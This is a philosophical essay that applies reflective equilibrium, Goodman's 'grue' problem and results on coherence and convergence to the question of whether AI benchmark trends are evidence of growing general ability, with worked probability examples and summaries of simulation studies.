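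### Goodman's answer to Hume

Hume had argued that no observation can prove that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman replied that induction needs no such proof, only the kind of justification that deduction has. People justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by showing that they allow the arguments people accept on reflection and exclude the ones people reject. This is circular, but Goodman thought the circle was virtuous because people amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend.

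A judgement about a particular case can give us reason to revise a rule. The rule "a trend that has held for ten years will continue" implies that a ten-year-old who grows six centimetres a year will be over three metres tall at forty, so nobody keeps the rule in that form. Correction also works in the other direction. A gambler who understands the rule that spins of a fair wheel are independent should give up the inference that black is due after eight reds in a row, however sure it feels.

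Goodman also showed that a rule can fit every past case and still be a bad one. Call a thing "grue" if somebody examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second rule implies that any emerald nobody examines before 2030 is blue. Similarly, any current data that fit "capabilities grow with scale" also fit "capabilities grow with scale until 2030 and then stop". Goodman's solution was to favour terms like "green", which people have often used in past predictions.

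### What goes into an equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used it to look for principles of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Logicians also use it, starting from judgements about particular arguments. *Reflective equilibrium in logic* (Martin, 2024) criticises them for not making clear what their data are. This lack of clarity would be an even more serious problem in a dispute over which data are relevant, so the principles and judgements need to be clearly specified.

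Published uses of the method in AI concern values. Matthew Brophy, for example, proposed in 2025 using it to align language models. The rest of this section applies it to the evidence for AI progress, which goes beyond anything these philosophers have proposed, although Goodman first described the method in his work on induction.

In this application, a judgement is a verdict about whether some observation is evidence for some claim. A believer in the scaling premise and a sceptic might well share these:

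- A model's score on questions it saw in training is not evidence of ability.
- Passing a driving test is evidence that a person can drive on other roads.
- The rise of chess programs was not evidence that computers would soon do every kind of intellectual work.

A principle is a general rule about evidence. For example, if success on a test would count in favour of a claim, failure must count against it.

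Background theories come from other fields. Statistics covers what a sample shows about cases outside it, and machine learning covers how training on one task affects performance on another. Economics can change how much a verdict matters. If software takes up 80% of the time in a research project and AI makes that part instantaneous, the other 20% still limits the project to at most five times its original speed. Someone who accepts this calculation should see rapid progress in coding as weaker evidence of a research explosion than someone who ignores the remaining 20%.

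Rawls admitted only considered judgements to the process, meaning those a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The last condition is hard to meet in AI, where many well-informed people own shares in AI companies or have staked their reputation on a forecast. Excluding all of them would leave few people who know how the tests work. It seems more practical to ask whether someone would have reached the same verdict about a test if its results had supported the opposite conclusion.

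Rawls also proposed to set aside judgements that people hold with little confidence. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that even if such judgements will probably drop out during the process, that is no reason to dismiss them in advance. His objection is persuasive here because almost every honest judgement about which AI data are relevant is hesitant.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that match their initial judgements, with minor corrections to those judgements. Rawls favoured a wide equilibrium, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories, and may revise any judgement. Ideally, the person would consider every principle that could plausibly fit and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and compared his own theory of justice with only a few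 familiar rivals.

A sceptic might hold that METR's chart is no evidence about real work, but that METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed developers down, is strong evidence. The sceptic's principle is that a test counts only if it closely resembles real work. These judgements and the principle fit together well enough for a narrow equilibrium.

The sceptic's principle may exclude too much, since driving tests and mouse studies also leave out much of what they stand for. The trial covered 16 developers working on code they already knew well, so a principle strict enough to exclude the chart may exclude the trial too, at least as evidence about work in general. The sceptic could relax the principle and require only that the missing features would not change the result much. This version is easier to defend, but the sceptic then has to ask whether the chart's missing features, such as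 teamwork and scarce resources, would change the trend or only lower the whole curve.

### The independence constraint

The philosopher Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium, saw that a person could make a system look better supported than it is by choosing convenient background theories. He therefore required each background theory to have some support besides the judgements that the principles already match, because otherwise a wide equilibrium offers no more support than a narrow one.

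Suppose a believer judges that METR's chart is evidence of faster AI research, and defends this with the principle that progress on software tasks is evidence of progress in research. The believer then defends the principle by claiming that research consists mostly of software-like tasks. If the only reason to accept this claim is that it would explain why the chart matters, it adds no support for the judgement. A record of how AI researchers spend their working hours would provide independent support.

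Sceptics also need reasons that do not depend on anyone's verdict about the chart. Marcus doubts that progress in software carries over to other work, because programs can check code automatically. This reason meets the requirement, since researchers can test it by comparing training with and without automatic checks. A sceptic would be reasoning in a circle if they argued that software must be special because otherwise the chart would have to count as evidence.

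Breaking the constraint is a form of double counting. A consideration with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves a person from even odds to a probability of 0.75. If they count it again under another name, they multiply the odds by 3 again and arrive at 0.9.

The philosopher Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is superfluous. He argues that someone who invents background theories to suit their judgements isn't following the method, and that looking at enough cases would expose a principle that fits only by accident. Checking more cases may work in ethics, where philosophers can make up as many as they like. But few long trends in AI have known outcomes, so researchers have to rely more on independent theories to expose such principles.

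### What the initial judgements contribute

Catherine Elgin, who extended the method from ethics to knowledge in general, warns that the parts of a system may support each other only because its author has disregarded whatever did not fit. She therefore presumes in favour of keeping "initially tenable" commitments, those that had some credibility before the process began. A person needs a reason to give one up, though that reason may be a consideration that was not initially tenable itself.

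An old comparison with witnesses helps explain why initial credibility matters. Suppose three people independently report that a car ran a red light, and each is right 70% of the time. If the odds were even beforehand, their agreement raises the probability that the report is true to 93% (0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³)). If each is right only half the time, their agreement leaves the probability at 50%. If each is right 70% of the time but two of them merely repeat what the first said, the probability is only 70%.

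Verdicts about evidence can strengthen one another when they fit a single principle, but only if each has some credibility of its own and they do not share a source. Three verdicts that someone picked up from the same blog may count for little more than one.

DePaul disagrees with Elgin about the presumption. He would let people abandon their initial judgements wholesale, as they might after reading Marx or Nietzsche. Somebody could have a similar conversion about AI after reading Yudkowsky. In practice the two positions differ fairly little, because both allow people to give up any initial judgement.

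These questions bear on the regress that Longino described, in which the evidence for any linking assumption needs a linking assumption of its own. Foundationalists end the regress with beliefs that don't need support from other beliefs, while coherentists let beliefs support each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers read reflective equilibrium as coherentist, but some find a modest foundationalism in it, since a judgement has influence just because somebody holds it. The philosophers Claus Beisbart and Georg Brun have argued that the method does not imply coherentism. This matters for an empirical premise because a careful measurement should carry some weight even if it fits badly with everything else a person believes.

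### A formal model

Words like "fit" and "adjust" are vague, and critics have doubted that they describe a definite method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) responded in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* with a version of the method that a computer can run.

A topic consists of N sentences, their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. The person's commitments, C, are the sentences they currently accept. C can't contain both a sentence and its negation, but its sentences may still contradict each other once the arguments are applied. The theory, T, is a set of principles drawn from the same sentences and negations. It has to be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from it.

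Beisbart and colleagues score the result on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- Account is A = 1 − (D/N)². D adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the person does not accept.
- Systematicity is S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content. An empty theory scores 0.
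- Faithfulness is F = 1 − (d/N)², where d is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The total score is a weighted average:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

The three weights add up to 1. Starting from the initial commitments, the person picks the theory that gives the highest Z. They then keep that theory fixed and pick the commitments that give the highest Z. They alternate between these steps until neither changes anything. Z never falls and there are only finitely many states, so the procedure always stops. It can stop below the highest possible Z because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. In one set of 500 simulated runs, it reached the highest possible Z in 95% of them. A full equilibrium has the highest possible Z and a theory whose content matches the commitments exactly.

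Some critics call the method too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative it is depends on the weights, since more weight on faithfulness makes it more conservative. In their examples, they weight account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10. They describe the model as narrow equilibrium, but background theories can enter it because its list of arguments may include some that are valid only if those theories are true.

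### A worked example

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with the trolley problem, an ethical puzzle about killing one person to save five. The person initially judges that a bystander may divert a trolley towards one workman and away from five, but that two other ways of killing one to save five are wrong. A general principle against killing to save others fits the last two judgements but conflicts with the first. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person accepts the principle and gives up the first judgement.

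Claims about AI evidence can have the same structure. Replace the ethical sentences with these four:

- P: A steady trend on any test is evidence of growing general ability.
- B: The trend on recent AI benchmarks is such evidence.
- K: The trend in the ratings of chess programs is such evidence.
- L: The trend in pretraining loss is such evidence.

P implies B, K and L. The person starts by accepting B and L and rejecting K, and has no view on P.

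In the first step, the person looks for a theory. P agrees with two of the commitments but contradicts the one about chess, which adds 1 to D. P also implies itself, which the person does not yet accept, and this adds another 0.3. So D is 1.3, A is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894, and Z is 0.942. The best alternative that keeps the chess judgement uses all three initial judgements as principles. It fits almost perfectly but is less systematic, and its Z is 0.909. The person therefore adopts P.

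In the second step, the person adjusts the commitments to P. The highest score comes from accepting P and reversing the verdict on chess. A further round changes nothing, so the procedure stops there. The table compares this result with two ways of keeping the original verdict:

| Theory | Benchmarks, chess, loss | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes, yes, yes | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
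| P | yes, no, yes | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| The three initial judgements | yes, no, yes | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |

(The first two rows assume that the person accepts P, and the third that they reject it.)

Reversing one judgement lowers the score by only 0.006, but using three principles instead of one lowers it by 0.088. The list of three judgements would score higher than the first row only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity. The first row also scores highest with the weights in Beisbart and colleagues' examples.

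Other weights can give odd results. If all the weight went to account and systematicity, a person could reach a perfect score by holding K as their only principle and only commitment, even though they started by rejecting K. If faithfulness outweighs account, the second row scores higher than the first, although P contradicts the person's verdict on chess. Beisbart and colleagues therefore count a state as an equilibrium only if its theory and commitments are consistent with each other, however high its score.

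Although most people would think that the person in the example gave up the wrong belief, the conclusion is less absurd than it sounds. Chess programs improved partly because computers got faster, which later helped almost everything else in AI, so their ratings might have had a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. But in the example, something either is evidence or isn't, so a ratio of 1.01 counts the same as one of 100. Beisbart and colleagues concede that an account built on strict implication may be too demanding, and suggest that the list of arguments could include inductive ones.

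### A narrower principle

A believer who doesn't want to count chess would look for a better principle. Add a fifth sentence:

- Q: A steady trend on a test is evidence of growing general ability if, and only if, the test covers many kinds of task.

Assume for now that recent benchmarks together cover many kinds of task, that predicting text does too, and that chess is only one kind. Given these background facts, Q implies B and L and excludes both K and P. The procedure now selects Q, the person keeps all three initial judgements, and Z reaches its maximum of 1. With five sentences in the pool, the best state with P scores only slightly lower, at 0.996, but no state can score higher than the one with Q because 1 is the maximum.

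Without the words "and only if", the principle has no consequences for chess, and the person would have to add the chess verdict as a second principle. That state scores 0.986. Dropping the chess verdict and keeping only the shortened principle scores 0.996, the same as the best state with P. But if the procedure starts from the three judgements, it stops at 0.986, because reaching a higher score would mean changing the theory and the commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues ask whether justification comes from following the right procedure or from arriving at the best state, and in this case the procedure does not reach the best state.

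The formal model also has a blind spot. Consider another principle:

- R: A steady trend on a test is evidence of growing general ability if, and only if, the test is not chess.

R also scores a perfect 1 when it replaces Q, although it looks like an excuse. *Alternative Systematicity Measures*, a technical appendix on the model, notes that any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, however little it implies. Adding an exception clause to the principle therefore doesn't lower that score. One alternative discussed in the appendix is to count only what a theory implies beyond its own principles. That would break the tie between P and the shortened version of Q in favour of P, which implies more. But it would not distinguish Q from R, because they give the same answers about every test in the pool.

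This is Goodman's "grue" problem. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping such artificial terms out of the pool, but somebody still has to decide which terms are artificial. Q and R differ in whether anyone has an independent reason, from outside the pool, to think that breadth matters.

Statistics offers one. Suppose that when developers release a new AI system, its gain on each kind of task is the sum of a gain in general ability and a gain in skills specific to that task. Across systems, the general gains have a variance of τ² and the specific gains have a variance of σ². If the specific gains are unrelated to each other and to the general gain, they partly cancel in an average over m kinds of task. The share of the variation in average scores that comes from general ability is then:

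τ² / (τ² + σ²/m)

If τ² is 1 and σ² is 4 (invented values), the share is 20% for a test of one kind of task and 80% for a test of sixteen kinds. This reason for preferring Q, which has no counterpart for R, satisfies the independence constraint because statisticians would accept the calculation whatever they thought about chess programs.

The calculation also shows when Q fails. If developers train for all of the tasks at once, the specific gains rise together and no longer cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between them and the same variances, the share due to general ability cannot exceed one third, however many kinds of task there are. So the believer should amend Q to require that developers did not train for the tested tasks as a group.

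The amended principle makes the judgements it was meant to protect harder to defend. METR's tasks are mostly technical ones that a program can score. Developers have good reasons to train for tasks like these, so the set may be much less broad than it looks. OpenAI measures pretraining loss on code, which is only one kind of text. To keep L, the believer must also claim that predicting code draws on many different abilities, which is plausible but needs its own argument. If that argument fails, the believer has to give up either the principle or the verdict on loss.

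### What the premise gains

An equilibrium among rules of evidence supports an assumption that links the observations to the scaling premise, but it does not by itself make the premise more probable. Given that assumption, the observations must still raise the premise's probability.

The training sceptic in the earlier example gave the link between a benchmark and real ability a 20% chance, so no number of good scores could raise their probability for the premise above 0.556. Suppose the sceptic becomes 60% confident in the link for independent reasons, such as accepting the statistical argument for broad tests and learning that the developers had no access to the tasks. The limit on the total likelihood ratio then rises from 1.25 to 2.5, and the highest probability the scores can support rises to 0.714. If the sceptic instead learned that developers had trained for all of the tasks together,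 the sceptic would be less confident in the link, and the same scores would support the premise less.

So the scaling premise can be justified partly by coherence, because a person who accepts the scores needs the wider system to explain why they count as evidence. The system strengthens the premise only as far as its own parts have support. The background theories also must not rely on the premise. Someone who trusts pretraining loss because scaling works, and thinks scaling works because pretraining loss keeps falling, violates the independence constraint.

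Setting out the system of principles and judgements also makes the premise easier to attack, as happened with Cotra's forecast once others could see its inputs. A believer who reaches 0.714 this way has relied on the claims that the tests were broad, that skill on them correlates with skill elsewhere, and that developers did not train for them. A critic can investigate any of these claims without first agreeing that AI will keep improving. A sceptic may still build a different but equally coherent system, but will then have to defend a rival principle, such as one that excludes every test that can be scored automatically, and explain what it implies about other fields.

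## Does seeking coherence bring people to agreement, and to the truth?

Suppose that a believer in the scaling premise and a sceptic both work conscientiously towards reflective equilibrium. The believer adopts a principle that counts benchmark trends as evidence of growing ability, and the sceptic adopts one that excludes them. If both systems are coherent, coherence gives neither person a reason to change their view. Critics have long suspected that the method often ends in this kind of disagreement, and two papers published in 2023 tested the suspicion with computer simulations, with quite different results.

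### The no-convergence objection

Peter Singer raised an early version of the objection in 1974, and Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed it in 2010. They hold that a good method of inquiry should lead people who follow it perfectly towards the same view. Reflective equilibrium may not do this, because people start with different judgements and can keep some of the differences to the end. If so, Kelly and McGrath argue, reaching equilibrium is not enough to justify a belief. Other critics go further and say that the method could justify almost anything.

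Kelly and McGrath separate the question of whether a single person with a single starting point would reach a unique equilibrium from the harder question of whether people with different starting points would all reach the same one.

Some starting points also look hopeless. A person might sincerely judge that killing at random is a duty, and the usual version of the method would admit that judgement. Kelly and McGrath would admit only judgements the person is already justified in holding. Most defenders of the method reject this filter, because applying it requires deciding in advance what the method is supposed to work out. The filter would be especially hard to apply in a dispute about relevance, because the two sides disagree about which judgements about evidence are justified.

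Ideal Bayesians can fail to agree even when they observe the same endless data, just as people using reflective equilibrium can. But we know from theorems fairly exactly when Bayesians will fail to agree, and until recently nobody could specify this as exactly for reflective equilibrium.

### Pairs of people with different starting points

Freivogel used the formal model described earlier, in which a person alternately adjusts a theory and a set of commitments to get the highest score. The program generated 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight random arguments connecting them. For each topic, it randomly drew different starting commitments for two simulated people, who accept the same arguments and never interact.

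Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, the best result the model allows. Freivogel looked only at these, because a critic can't fairly blame the method for results that fall short of its own standard. In 10,440 of them (77%), only one full equilibrium was possible. In the rest, two or more adjustments tied for the best score at some point, and choosing differently between them led to different full equilibria.

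Agreement between people was much rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one possible equilibrium, and the two equilibria matched in only 648 of those pairs (27%).

Freivogel also used a looser standard, asking whether two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. Only 7% of pairs could at the start, but 31% could at the end. However, about one in six of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible, typically because the only theories that fitted both people's commitments were clumsy. Each person then chose a neater theory, and these theories conflicted. Compatibility can also be a weak form of agreement, since one person may have no view on what the other accepts.

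The main force for agreement seems to be systematicity, the preference for a few principles that cover many cases. Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights:

| Weight on systematicity | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end | Same equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13% | 23% | 15% |
| 0.35 | 7% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.55 | 18% | 57% | 34% |

The comparison is rough because the top row also gives much more weight to faithfulness, and the pairs in each row started from different levels of compatibility. Still, people who care more about simple, far-reaching principles do seem to agree more. However, two people could agree on a principle because it is simple and both be wrong. In the chess example, the same preference led someone to accept chess ratings as evidence of general ability.

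To test the charge that anything goes, Freivogel took 30 topics and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they produced only 22 different equilibria. The method therefore ruled out most combinations of views but no individual view, since in all 30 topics every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation in another. A single starting point almost never allowed that much freedom, as only eight of 30,879 such runs produced equilibria that together included every sentence and its negation.

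If disputes about AI evidence behave like these random subjects, the method can show a sceptic that certain combinations of verdicts are incoherent, but people who use it may still disagree about METR's chart.

### Ten people who judge one case at a time

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports a more pessimistic result from a different model. Its simulated people encounter cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone proposes a new thought experiment. A case is a combination of five features, each present or absent, so there are 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the maximum number of features by which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule.

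Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them. When the intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can change the central case or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. Nobody reopens an earlier verdict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the process so that every person is certain to reach an equilibrium.

The model is abstract, but it applies easily to tests of AI ability. Suppose a test can have five features: it is broad, it is realistic, its questions are new to the AI system, humans mark it, and its tasks take longer than an hour. Suppose also that two people, Ada and Ben, both start with the rule that a test is evidence of general ability if it has at least four of these features. They then find a broad, realistic test with new questions, whose tasks are short and marked by a program. It seems like good evidence to both of them,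 but it has only three of the features, so their rule excludes it.

Ada raises her tolerance to two missing features. Ben keeps his tolerance but changes his central case to a test with automatic marking. Either change lets the new test in, but Ada now accepts 16 of the 32 possible kinds of test and Ben accepts only six. They started with the same rule and the same intuition, and the method gives no way to decide which of them made the better repair.

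Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated this process in communities of ten. When people started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average, so hardly anyone agreed. When they all started with the same rule, they agreed more, but this agreement declined as they had intuitions about more of the cases. In the model, each additional intuition can create another conflict, which people may resolve in different ways.

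People who made repairs mostly by adjusting their tolerance diverged less than people who mostly changed their central case, because there are fewer tolerances to choose from. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also made the intuitions systematic, so that every case that seemed acceptable shared a certain feature. This helped only when few cases came with intuitions, and the benefit was gone once a tenth of them did.

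Communities came close to full agreement only if people shared the starting rule, the habits of repair, a ranking of which features matter most, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Even then, such agreement was not guaranteed. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this combination very unlikely in real life. When people failed to agree, their final rules usually didn't overlap much.

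### Why the two studies differ

The people in Freivogel's model see every sentence at once, compare whole theories, and can take back any commitment. The people in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model see one case at a time and cannot revise their earlier verdicts, so the order of the cases and the choice of repair have lasting effects. They also get no reward for finding a more systematic rule, and that reward seems to produce the agreement in Freivogel's model.

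The two studies also measure different things. Freivogel compares two people, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter count the equilibria in a group of ten. If each person were equally likely to land on any of four equilibria, two people would agree 25% of the time, close to Freivogel's figure, but ten people would all agree only about once in 262,000 runs. So part of the contrast between "some agreement" and "almost none" comes from group size.

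Research on AI progress partly resembles both models. New tests and new AI systems arrive one at a time, and people tend to judge each by a rule they formed earlier. But they can revise old verdicts, so a person who dismissed benchmarks in 2023 can reconsider them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model makes verdicts permanent, which probably exaggerates how far people drift apart. Freivogel's model probably exaggerates how often their views coincide, because it has only seven sentences and a realistic dispute has far more, with more room for ties.

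Neither model lets people talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would help a great deal, and point to courts, where judges try to rule consistently with earlier decisions instead of each starting afresh. Neither model allows for some initial judgements being more credible than others. The models also contain no facts about the world that could make the judgements right or wrong, so even complete agreement in the simulations would not be evidence that the judgements were true.

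### How a coherent story can be false

Coherence is a relation among a person's beliefs, and even a fictional story can be highly coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two old objections based on this. The isolation objection is that fit within a system gives no guidance about anything outside it. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system there may be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it.

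Making a story more coherent can even make it less likely to be true. In the encyclopedia's example, Jane says that an animal called Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These reports seem to conflict until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both can be true. But "a flightless bird that is a penguin" can't be more probable than "a flightless bird".

Suppose that 1% of the animals Tweety might be are penguins, 1% are other flightless birds, 49% are birds that fly and 49% are flightless animals that aren't birds. Each speaker is ten times as likely to make a report if it is true as if it is false, and the speakers don't influence each other. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the probability that both are right is 17%, and the probability that Tweety is a penguin is 8.5%. If a third speaker, Rick, then independently reports that Tweety is a penguin, that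 probability rises from 8.5% to 48%.

Inventing the penguin to tidy up the story makes the story more coherent but less probable, whereas hearing about the penguin from Rick makes it more coherent and more probable. The same applies to explanations of AI progress. If benchmark scores stalled for a year, someone who believes AI is still progressing could restore coherence by supposing that developers were hiding their best models. As a guess, this would give little support to their belief, but it could give strong support if a well-placed source reported it.

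### Agreement among worthless reports

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses who agree. He held that, as in the red-light example, their agreement supports what they say only if each witness has some credibility on their own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only explanation, even if none of them had any credibility individually.

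Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 gave proofs that favour Lewis. Let A be the claim that both witnesses report. The proofs assume that once we fix whether A is true, one witness's report doesn't affect the probability of the other's. Their likelihood ratios then multiply:

odds of A after both reports = odds of A before × L₁ × L₂

A witness with no credibility has a ratio of 1, so adding more such witnesses changes nothing, however striking their agreement looks.

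A similar limit applies in relevance disputes. A sceptic who gives every benchmark a ratio of exactly 1, and regards the benchmarks as independent given the premise, has no reason to change their mind when twenty of them point the same way. The believer has to show either that at least one benchmark is evidence on its own, or that the benchmarks are not independent in this sense. The inspectors in the earlier example illustrate the second option, since their clearance mattered only in combination with the scores.

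Huemer has since changed his mind about his proof. He now thinks that other definitions of independence and of "no credibility" are more natural, and that under those, coherence can create some justification from nothing. According to the encyclopedia, he has shown that this is possible but not that it follows. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, examines such proofs using the philosopher Paul Thagard's model, in which beliefs cohere when one explains another, and argues that BonJour's failure may come from the probabilistic framework. But Thagard's theory also treats observation reports as somewhat acceptable on their own. Few people on either side seem to want to do without a starting point that has some initial credibility.

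### Is the more coherent system more likely to be true?

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that no coherence ranking based only on the probabilities of the claims can guarantee that, among sets of claims from equally reliable sources, the more coherent set is the more probable one. For such rankings, even this weaker claim for coherence, which would still have been useful, is false in general.

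In their proof, n sources each report one claim. A source's report depends only on whether its own claim is true. Let x be the probability of a report if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true, so that a lower x means a more reliable source. (This is the likelihood ratio turned upside down.) Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the claims are false. Then:

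P(all claims true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims, here called A and B:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One claim false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Two claims false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Three claims false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All true, given reliable sources (x = 0.1) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| All true, given weaker sources (x = 0.5) | 0.17 | 0.15 |

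Set B is more probable when the sources are reliable, and set A is more probable when they are weaker. Reliable sources rarely make even one mistake, so the main threat to the whole set is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in A. Weaker sources could easily make two mistakes, which is a bigger threat to B. So whichever set a person calls more coherent, it is the less probable of the two at some level of reliability.

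One popular measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. On this measure A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.05, which matches the impression that the claims in A tend to be true or false together. Yet A is less likely than B to be true when the sources are reliable.

Olsson proved a similar theorem with only two witnesses who make the same report. He fixed the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable and varied the initial probability of their claim. For any measure of coherence that responds to such changes, there is a case where more coherence goes with a lower probability of truth.

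Coherence can still be useful despite these results. Bovens and Hartmann show that when two pairs of claims have the same joint probability beforehand, the more coherent pair ends up more probable, at least on the measures of coherence they know of. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* they describe coherence as a property that raises confidence, other things being equal, if the sources are independent and partly reliable. They suspect the mistake is to expect a definite coherence ranking for every two sets. In simulations, Staffan Angere found that most increases in coherence go with increases in probability on almost all the established measures. Incoherence is also often a good warning that something in a system needs revising.

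But a believer can't settle the dispute by arguing that their system scores higher for coherence than the sceptic's, because the sceptic's system could still be more probable even if the scores are right. The two would have to examine where the parts of each system came from and how reliable those sources are.

### Researchers as witnesses

The proofs assume that each report depends only on the fact it is about, not on other reports. Bovens and Hartmann point out that sources who act in unison are no better than a single source. Researchers who trained in the same departments, read the same forecasts and argue with the same colleagues do not meet the independence assumption.

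Even a modest suspicion that researchers share a source can destroy most of the value of a consensus. Suppose that the odds are even beforehand and that each researcher is right 70% of the time. Perhaps they judged independently, or perhaps they all took their view from one source, which is also right 70% of the time. The table gives the probability that they are right if they all agree:

| Researchers who agree | Certainly independent | 10% chance of a shared source | 50% chance of a shared source |
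|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 82% | 75% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 87% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 76% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 70% | 70% |

With a 10% chance of a shared source, confidence peaks at four agreeing researchers and then falls. Twenty independent judges who are each right only 70% of the time would hardly ever all agree, so unanimity on that scale suggests that they share a source. If they do, their agreement counts for no more than one opinion. Real dependence is usually only partial, since people who read the same things still think for themselves to some extent. The model leaves this out, so it probably understates a large consensus's value as evidence.

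A shared view may still be true, and it remains as credible as whatever it came from. The same applies to sceptics, who may have taken their distrust of benchmarks from a few well-known critics. A survey of how many experts accept the scaling premise doesn't show which column of the table applies.

Someone who doubts a consensus could therefore learn more by asking people in different fields than by asking one more researcher from the same circle. An economist who studies what firms produce with AI and a researcher who studies pretraining loss have different data and probably different teachers. If they reach the same conclusion without consulting each other, their agreement is much closer to two independent pieces of evidence.

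### Finding where two people parted

Defenders of reflective equilibrium have several replies, one of which is that the judgements we start from have some initial credibility. Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral judgement is no reason to think it credible. Defenders of the method in ethics mostly answer that reflection on a wide range of theories makes the resulting judgements more credible than the initial ones. Judgements about evidence allow a more direct answer, because they can have a track record. If someone has often judged correctly which tests would predict performance at work, their judgement of a new test deserves some credit before anyone checks what it coheres with.

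Wide background theories can also help people compensate for the influence of how cases are presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium describes a study in which the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers, and neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect. Someone who knows about this effect, and who saw METR's chart before reading about the trial in which AI tools slowed developers down, can ask what they would have thought if they had read about the trial first. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, people who can't do this remain affected by the order in which they encountered the cases.

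The philosopher T. M. Scanlon denies that someone who has followed the method of reflective equilibrium conscientiously must be justified in accepting the result. When two people reach different equilibria, he suggests that they go back and find out why. They may have started with different judgements, revised them differently, or considered different principles. Wherever they diverged, both should ask whether they still think they made the better decision.

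For Ada and Ben this is easy. They began to disagree when Ada raised her tolerance and Ben changed his central case. Ada's repair assumes that a test can safely lack any two of the five features, and Ben's treats automatic marking as the normal case. METR found that maintainers would reject some code fixes that pass automatic tests, which counts against Ben's choice if the question is how useful an AI system is today. Ada's repair is also doubtful, because it would accept a test that is neither broad nor realistic. They may well decide that both repairs were careless, and look for a rule for which missing features matter.

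Real people seldom know their own history so exactly, and many couldn't say which case first made them trust or distrust benchmarks. But they can still describe what they would have to change in their current views to accept the other person's verdict, and that is often enough to find the disputed step. Scanlon's advice also fits Freivogel's suggestion that people should report an equilibrium together with what went into it, including the starting judgements, the background arguments and the weights. Without this information, the other side wouldn't know where to begin examining the conclusion.

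### Is pluralism acceptable for a factual premise?

Sometimes two people who disagree will each review the decisions that led to their view and still stand by all of them. Scanlon thinks both may then be justified. He calls this pluralism and denies that it is relativism, because the judgement that two positions are equally well supported is itself objective. Freivogel draws the same conclusion from the simulations. Michael DePaul expects that even the wide method would leave a small number of significantly different moral views.

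In ethics, many philosophers can accept that people may reach different reflective equilibria. Rawls at one point called the method a kind of psychology that does not presuppose objective moral truths. If there are no such truths, two people in different equilibria need not be making a mistake. Moral realists, who think there are such truths, find this divergence harder to accept, and Michael Smith appears to hold that moral realism is true only if rational inquirers would converge.

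The scaling premise is more like the realist's case. The precise version given earlier will have proved true or false by the end of 2027, if its proviso holds. A believer and a sceptic who take opposite sides on it can't both be right, however well each has reasoned.

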